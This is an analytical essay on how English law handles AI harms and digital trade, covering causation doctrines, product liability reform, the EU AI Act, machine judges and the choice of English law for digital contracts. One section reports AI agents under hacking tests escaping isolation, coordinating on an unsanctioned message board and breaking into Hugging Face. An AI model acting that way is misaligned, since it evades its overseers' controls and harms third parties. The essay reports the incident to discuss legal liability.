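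English law has two further doctrines for cases where causation is hard to prove. Under the first, a claimant may need to prove only that a breach materially contributed to the damage. The drafters imagined two waste plants, one run by people and one by AI, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. The second comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), a case about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Scientists could not tell which of several exposures had caused the disease, so the House of Lords held that a claimant need only show that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied this exception outside personal injury.

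Lavy cited the mesothelioma cases as a reason to think the causation gap is, in the Law Gazette's paraphrase, "more theoretical than real". Those cases would not help much in the example of the teenager and the chatbot. Both doctrines deal mainly with several wrongdoers or several exposures, whereas the app developer would probably argue that the teenager was already in distress and would have self-harmed anyway. Testing the chatbot with better controls can show what it would have said, but not what the teenager would then have done.

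### The product liability review

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. In October 2026 the Commission published provisional proposals, listed on its *Product liability* page, and it is consulting on them until 14 January 2027. The definition of "product" would cover software and AI systems however a company supplies them. In cases of exceptional evidential difficulty, courts could presume that a product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. The proposals would also create a new framework for psychiatric harm and provide compensation for lost or corrupted data.

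These changes would help the teenager considerably, because the family would not have to show that the developer had been careless. They would have to show that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the injury, and causation would still be difficult to prove.

Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reported that Lavy said at the launch that remedies for AI harms do "not require a new liability regime". The Commission's plan is technically consistent with this, since it would extend an existing regime to software. But Parliament would have to make the change, and the proposals are much longer and more detailed than the one-clause Act on digital assets that Vos admired. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Its digital assets report took more than two years to become law, and with a similar delay, a new Act would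 not pass until around 2030.

### What liability cannot do

The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful before anyone suffers harm, but the effect is weaker if few victims sue. A claimant needs evidence, money for lawyers and a defendant that can afford to pay. IPPR's *Empowering people to hold tech accountable* argues that UK civil procedure "thwarts" people who try to take technology companies to court. An AI system can also slightly harm a million people, none of whom has lost enough to justify a claim. Courts sometimes grant injunctions to prevent harm, but someone must ask for one, and no court inspects AI models or licenses their release.

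The EU's AI Act imposes duties before harm occurs. Article 14, which Vos quoted in Sydney, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The UKJT has pointed out that the Act does not deal with private law liability for AI harm, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. A finding that English law can compensate most victims therefore does little to show whether Britain needs preventive rules like the Act's.

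In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights urged the government to introduce new AI legislation (So, 2026, *Human rights committee urges UK government to introduce new AI legislation*). It described the UK's legal landscape as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The government had two months to reply. The committee said ministers had so far concentrated on economic growth, though they had also taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security.

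The committee and the UKJT were mostly looking at different harms, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The committee heard about sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. The UKJT's drafters had excluded deliberate harm, public authorities and data protection. The deepfakes are usually deliberate, and the other two examples largely concern public authorities or data protection. English private law could deal well with a radiologist's mistake and still offer little to a prisoner whom an algorithm has wrongly labelled dangerous.

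### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An August report by the independent evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

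If Hugging Face sued under English law, it would have an obvious defendant, because OpenAI had built the agents and set them to work. The drafters' view of autonomous acts would also help, since a company that tests agents on hacking can foresee that they may hack something. Compensation is less certain, because negligence law rarely compensates a stranger for purely financial loss, which makes up much of the cost of a break-in. In the United States, California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

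EU regulation did not prevent the break-in either. The Commission's new powers began in August, after the attack, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act. A useful rule would have to cover models that a company is still testing, and an inspector would have to check that the company had isolated them. Britain has so far promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin (2026) reported in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that it was unclear whether ministers were considering civil liability, statutory duties for software vendors, or both. The plan targets insecure products, so it may not cover companies whose AI agents do the hacking.

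### Vos's limit on machine judges

Vos does want limits set in advance on the use of AI to make court decisions. In Sydney he called for the legal profession to establish "red lines" quickly, before economic pressure settles the matter. His own red line is that no court should impose a machine's decision on people who have not given informed consent. He has no objection if they consent, and he expects many will because machine decisions will be cheaper and faster.

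His legal argument rests on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal". Vos thinks an AI system can probably never be one, though he acknowledged that others disagree. He also said that the right to a human judge is so deeply entrenched that only legislation could remove it. If he is right, the law already contains this red line.

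Vos found it harder to say how much help a human judge may take from a machine. Official guidance makes judges personally responsible for their decisions, but he predicted that a judge who receives 1,000 machine recommendations will end up approving them because of time and money pressures. The same problem affects Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies on human oversight, and the AI statement, whose drafters expect professionals to check what their systems produce. A radiologist with 1,000 scans to confirm may be no more careful than the judge. Negligence law can make the radiologist's employer pay for a missed tumour, but a regulator could limit in advance how many scans a radiologist has to confirm.

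## Why does Vos want digital trade to choose English law, and will it?

Vos expects one or two legal systems to dominate digital trade. He wants English law to be one of them because he thinks it would bring Britain a great deal of business. English law already has a strong position in shipping, insurance and finance, but there is little data on how often people choose it for digital deals.

### How a deal gets its governing law

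Companies that trade across borders usually name a governing law in their contracts, but Vos (2022) said in a Bank of England speech, *The economic value of English law in relation to DLT*, that it was "vanishingly rare" for them to negotiate the point. (DLT is distributed ledger technology, which includes blockchains.) Most industries follow habit. Reinsurance contracts, which insure insurance companies, are customarily governed by English law "for no better reason than they have been ...".

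If the parties have not chosen a law, a court must decide which country's law applies. New Law Journal's *Reforms proposed to digital disputes jurisdiction* (2025) explains that the traditional rules depend on where things are, which causes problems for a ledger that records transactions in many places at once. English judges have begun to look at where the owner lives instead. Dechert's *Home advantage* reports that the judge in Smithers thought tort claims about a cryptoasset should be heard by the courts of the place where its owner lives. That helps a theft victim who lives in London, but it is less useful when the dispute is about who the owner is.

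Large sums can depend on which country's law applies. In July 2026 the High Court heard arguments about more than 61,000 bitcoins seized in Britain's largest cryptocurrency money-laundering case. Caixin's *U.K. Court Weighs Fate of 61,000 Bitcoins Seized in Massive Chinese Fraud* (2026) reported that English law could allow 16,000 Chinese fraud victims to claim property rights in the coins. The court later ruled that Chinese law must govern their claims, which improved the UK's chances of keeping more than £5 billion, according to Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim*. English judges had recognised bitcoin as property years earlier, but that is of little use to people whose rights depend on another country's law.

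### The economic case

Vos was already making an economic argument soon after the Brexit referendum. According to Legal Futures' *Vos*, he told the Scottish bar that UK-based law should govern international financial smart contracts, partly because a client who hires a UK lawyer for an international project is more likely to also hire UK accountants, engineers and architects.

Vos developed the argument in a 2022 speech, which he later published in a law journal. Investors take risks more readily when they trust the law behind a deal. A ledger that spans many countries cannot easily operate under many systems of private law, so he expected the market to settle on one or two. Because habit usually determines the choice, a system established early is likely to keep the business. He spoke of a "big economic prize" if English law succeeded. Its rivals included the laws of New York, Singapore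 and Hong Kong, and several smaller countries had passed statutes to attract crypto businesses.

The existing business is large. Business Quarter's *Government targets growth through legal services* (2026) reported that English law governed more than £250 trillion of derivatives transactions in 2025 and about half of international seaborne trade. (Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate.) But these figures measure the size of the deals, and Britain earns only a tiny fraction of that, with legal services exports worth just over £10 billion.

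Vos had some reason to think that a non-binding document could give investors certainty. In 1983 two barristers, Leonard Hoffmann and Mary Arden, wrote an opinion on what it means for company accounts to give a "true and fair view". Nearly 40 years later people still relied on it, and Vos thought it had made lengthy litigation unnecessary. He had the barristers' opinion in mind when he proposed the first legal statement.

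It is less clear that business waits for legal certainty. According to figures Vos quoted in 2022, privately issued digital assets grew from about $14 billion in November 2016 to $3 trillion five years later, while their legal status was unsettled in much of the world. AI has also spread quickly without clear rules on liability. In *The International Jurisdiction Taskforce*, Vos (2025) acknowledged that nobody was asking whether AI would reach the mainstream, because it was "happening in every industry".

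He has an answer to both examples. Early crypto buyers were enthusiasts, while he was concerned with mainstream investors. He also said liability worries were thought to discourage professional firms from using some AI tools, though he gave no figures. Legal certainty may therefore matter more to cautious institutions than to the overall growth of a technology.

### The Digital Dispute Resolution Rules

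Clear rights are less useful if they take years to enforce. In 2021 the UKJT published the Digital Dispute Resolution Rules, standard terms that parties can include in a contract. An arbitrator (a private judge whose decision the parties agree to accept) or an expert then decides any dispute under English law. The process is meant to be fast enough for digital transactions, and the parties can remain anonymous.

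The most unusual feature of the rules is that the arbitrator can use a private key to carry out a decision directly on the ledger. Normally, if the losing side refuses to pay, the winner has to ask a court to enforce the decision. If a smart contract paid for a cargo that never arrived, for example, the arbitrator could return the buyer's tokens without the seller's help. But this works only if the arbitrator has a key that controls the tokens. If the seller has already moved them to another wallet, the arbitrator is no better placed than a court. The rules also don't apply to a hacker, who never agreed to them.

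Vos said in 2022 that technology companies were starting to adopt the rules, "slowly at first". By March 2025 he called them "widely adopted". He gave no figures on either occasion, and arbitration is usually private, so the claim is hard to check. In November 2025 he suspected that the rules would need to be "amended and refined".

### AI liability in the EU and the United States

Vos makes the same economic argument about AI. In Sydney in August 2026, he said that commercial parties would choose legal systems that made clear who was liable for harm. He thought the EU and the United States both lacked this clarity.

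The EU had planned an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove causation. A claimant would have had to show that someone had breached a duty of care, that there was damage, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did. The court would then have presumed the link between the breach and the AI's output unless the defendant disproved it. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. A month later, Vos still described it as work in progress when he gave it as one of the reasons for preparing an AI statement.

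The EU now relies on its Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, which extends strict liability for defective products to software and AI systems. It is less clear when the directive covers online services such as chatbots. The European Law Institute, a legal research body, identified three possible routes to liability. The service may itself be software that a company has put on the market, depend on defective software in the background, or be a component of a product such as an app. Vos thought these complexities would probably lead to "legal difficulty and even confusion".

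In the United States, the main uncertainty is whether developers can argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, shields an AI system's output from legal claims. American courts have reached conflicting decisions, and the Supreme Court has not ruled definitively.

Vos's comparison is fairer to the United States than to the EU. An American developer might defeat a claim on constitutional grounds before a court considers whether the developer was careless, and English law has no defence of comparable strength. EU law lets victims of defective software recover without proving fault, and the uncertainty there is about the limits of that rule. English law gives those victims less protection, and the Law Commission's proposal to treat software as a product may bring the same arguments about limits to England. English negligence law is also largely untested on AI, while American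 courts have begun to decide cases.

Clear English rules on negligence may encourage companies to use AI in England, but they are a weak reason to put a contract under English law. In November 2025 Vos said that contract law was obviously adequate between commercial parties, so the AI statement would focus on harm to third parties. Third parties do not choose a governing law. If an AI tool injures a patient in Lyon, French law will normally govern a tort claim, whatever law the hospital and the developer chose for their contract. Habit may not favour England here either. Vos noted in Sydney that the most widely used language models are American and that US or New York law underlies their use.

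### A ledger with no location

The Law Commission has proposed new rules for disputes that do not clearly belong to any country. Its June 2025 consultation paper focused on wholly decentralised uses of ledgers, according to SCL's *Law Commission seeks views about the law on digital assets* (2025).

Victims of crypto fraud often do not know who has their coins and need information from an exchange abroad. Under one proposal, an English court could order disclosure without a full claim already under way. The victim would have to show that no foreign court was realistically available, that the case had a sufficient link with England, and that the case had a "certain strength".

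The other proposal concerns assets that people can reach from anywhere. The Commission suggested that a court should stop searching for the one country whose law applies and accept that every country's law, or none, would be equally appropriate. The court would then aim for a just result after considering a wide range of factors, including the parties' legitimate expectations. This avoids assigning a bitcoin an artificial location but makes the outcome harder to predict, because two judges could weigh the same factors differently.

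Vos called some of the Law Commission's suggestions "radical", but he expected mainstream investors to choose a law for their dealings on a ledger, "just as they do now off-chain". They probably will when they know whom they are dealing with, but their choice does not bind a thief, a stranger who buys stolen coins or a creditor of a bankrupt exchange. According to the Commission's *Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law*, the consultation closed in September 2025 and the Commission is still preparing its final report.

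Another way to reduce the problem is to make national laws more alike. Vos had come to think that English reforms alone were not enough. In *The Digital Trading Revolution*, Vos (2024) said that paperless trade would not replace paper until the other main commercial systems allowed it. A trader with an electronic bill of lading may still need a paper one if the cargo is going to a country that recognises only paper.

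The International Jurisdiction Taskforce, formed in July 2025, brings together legal experts from the UK, the United States, France, Singapore, Japan and Australia, with participation from the EU. Its first paper, published in February 2026, compared how these seven jurisdictions treat digital assets. Vos (2026), in *Property (digital assets)*, listed the four areas it chose for further work:

- **Control:** a definition that suits any technology and works in both common law countries and civil law countries, where a written code is the main source of private law.
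- **Transfer:** when a transfer takes effect, and when an honest buyer can keep an asset that someone else once owned.
- **Tokenisation:** when a token is itself the asset and when it only represents a claim to something else, with guidance on the governing law.
- **Custody and insolvency:** minimum standards for firms that hold customers' assets, including how they keep those assets separate and what they disclose about reusing them as collateral.

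These are sensible subjects, because an honest buyer should get the same result in London and Paris. But China and India are not represented, although Vos said in 2022 that their laws could not be ignored. The dispute over the 61,000 bitcoins also depended on Chinese law.

The project also weakens part of the economic case. If the main legal systems treat digital assets the same way, traders have less reason to choose English law beyond the quality of England's courts and lawyers. Digital trade could benefit from this alignment even if little of it comes to London.

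### Are traders choosing English law?

Vos recalled in March 2025 that in early speeches he used to predict more than 3 trillion smart contracts a year within five years. He said such predictions needed frequent review but gave no current figure. There does not seem to be a public count of smart contracts under English law, and counting programs on blockchains would not provide one, because many of them create no legal obligations.

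The other evidence is indirect. Vos says courts in many countries have cited and endorsed the 2019 statement. That shows its influence, but traders have one less reason to choose English law when a foreign court adopts the same reasoning. In 2022 the UKJT collected examples of smart contracts in use, including insurance that pays out instantly and systems for buying and registering houses. Two years later Vos admitted that paperless trade had taken longer than many had hoped, and the international taskforce intends to study why finance and transport are resisting it.

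The clearest growth he has cited is in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually against the dollar. He quoted figures showing that monthly trade in them rose from $6 billion in February 2025 to $10 billion in August. He connected this with a US statute that set up federal regulation of stablecoins, but the statute passed only in July, so it cannot explain all the growth. Still, Vos said in 2022 that regulation "is often determinative" of where digital businesses set up and which law they use. If so, good private law will not be enough to attract them.

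The government now has its own plan to win this business, the Ministry of Justice's *English Law Promotion Strategy* (2026). The five-year programme, published on 1 December, has 27 commitments and is meant to protect English law's position in established markets and expand its role in growing ones, including AI and digital assets. Rose (2026), in *Government English law strategy highlights legal regulation review*, reports that ministers will work with the Law Commission on law reform in both fields and plan to approach technology developers and users "before contractual choices become settled". That timing fits Vos's account of habit, since a company is easier to persuade before it has a standard contract. The government will review progress every year, and the reviews would be more useful if it also counted how often new digital contracts name English law.

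New statutes may be part of the effort, although Vos has usually wanted as little legislation as possible. A report by the consultancy Hook Tangaza (2026) for the Ministry of Justice urged the government to invest in the courts and in new legislation, particularly on technology and financial services, according to Legal Futures' *Invest in courts and legislation "to boost economic growth"*.

### Can the UKJT judge the law it promotes?

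The UKJT promotes English law and publishes opinions on whether English law is adequate. In November 2025, eight months before the UKJT published its AI statement, Vos said the statement "may conclude" that English law was well equipped to deal with harm caused by AI, and that he hoped it would be an example of English legal leadership. He repeated the prediction in March 2026. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the taskforce knew what answer it wanted.

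The March remark is less troubling than it looks, because the consultation on the draft had already closed and Vos presumably knew what the draft said. The November remark is more awkward, though he also said then that the statement would address whether new legislation was needed. A stronger reply is that Lavy's team of outside lawyers, not Vos, wrote the statement, and they changed their draft after consulting on it. They also acknowledged that some victims would receive nothing if nobody had been careless, which does little to promote English law.

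But the taskforce chooses which subjects to examine, and lawyers who practise English law benefit when more people use it. The taskforce's 2023 statement on digital securities, such as shares and bonds issued on a ledger, went beyond legal analysis when it called English law "well placed to become a global standard", a phrase quoted in Legal Futures' *Digital securities "can be accommodated" within existing English law*. Vos also headed the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal, which hears appeals on these questions. He said in 2019 that he was not endorsing the drafters' answers, but a trial judge might still hesitate to reject a document so closely associated with him.

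The Law Commission, whose job is to recommend reform, largely agreed with the UKJT about smart contracts and cryptoassets. On AI, the two bodies differ more in emphasis than in their reading of the law. Both recognise that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 leaves out much software, but only the Commission has proposed to change it.
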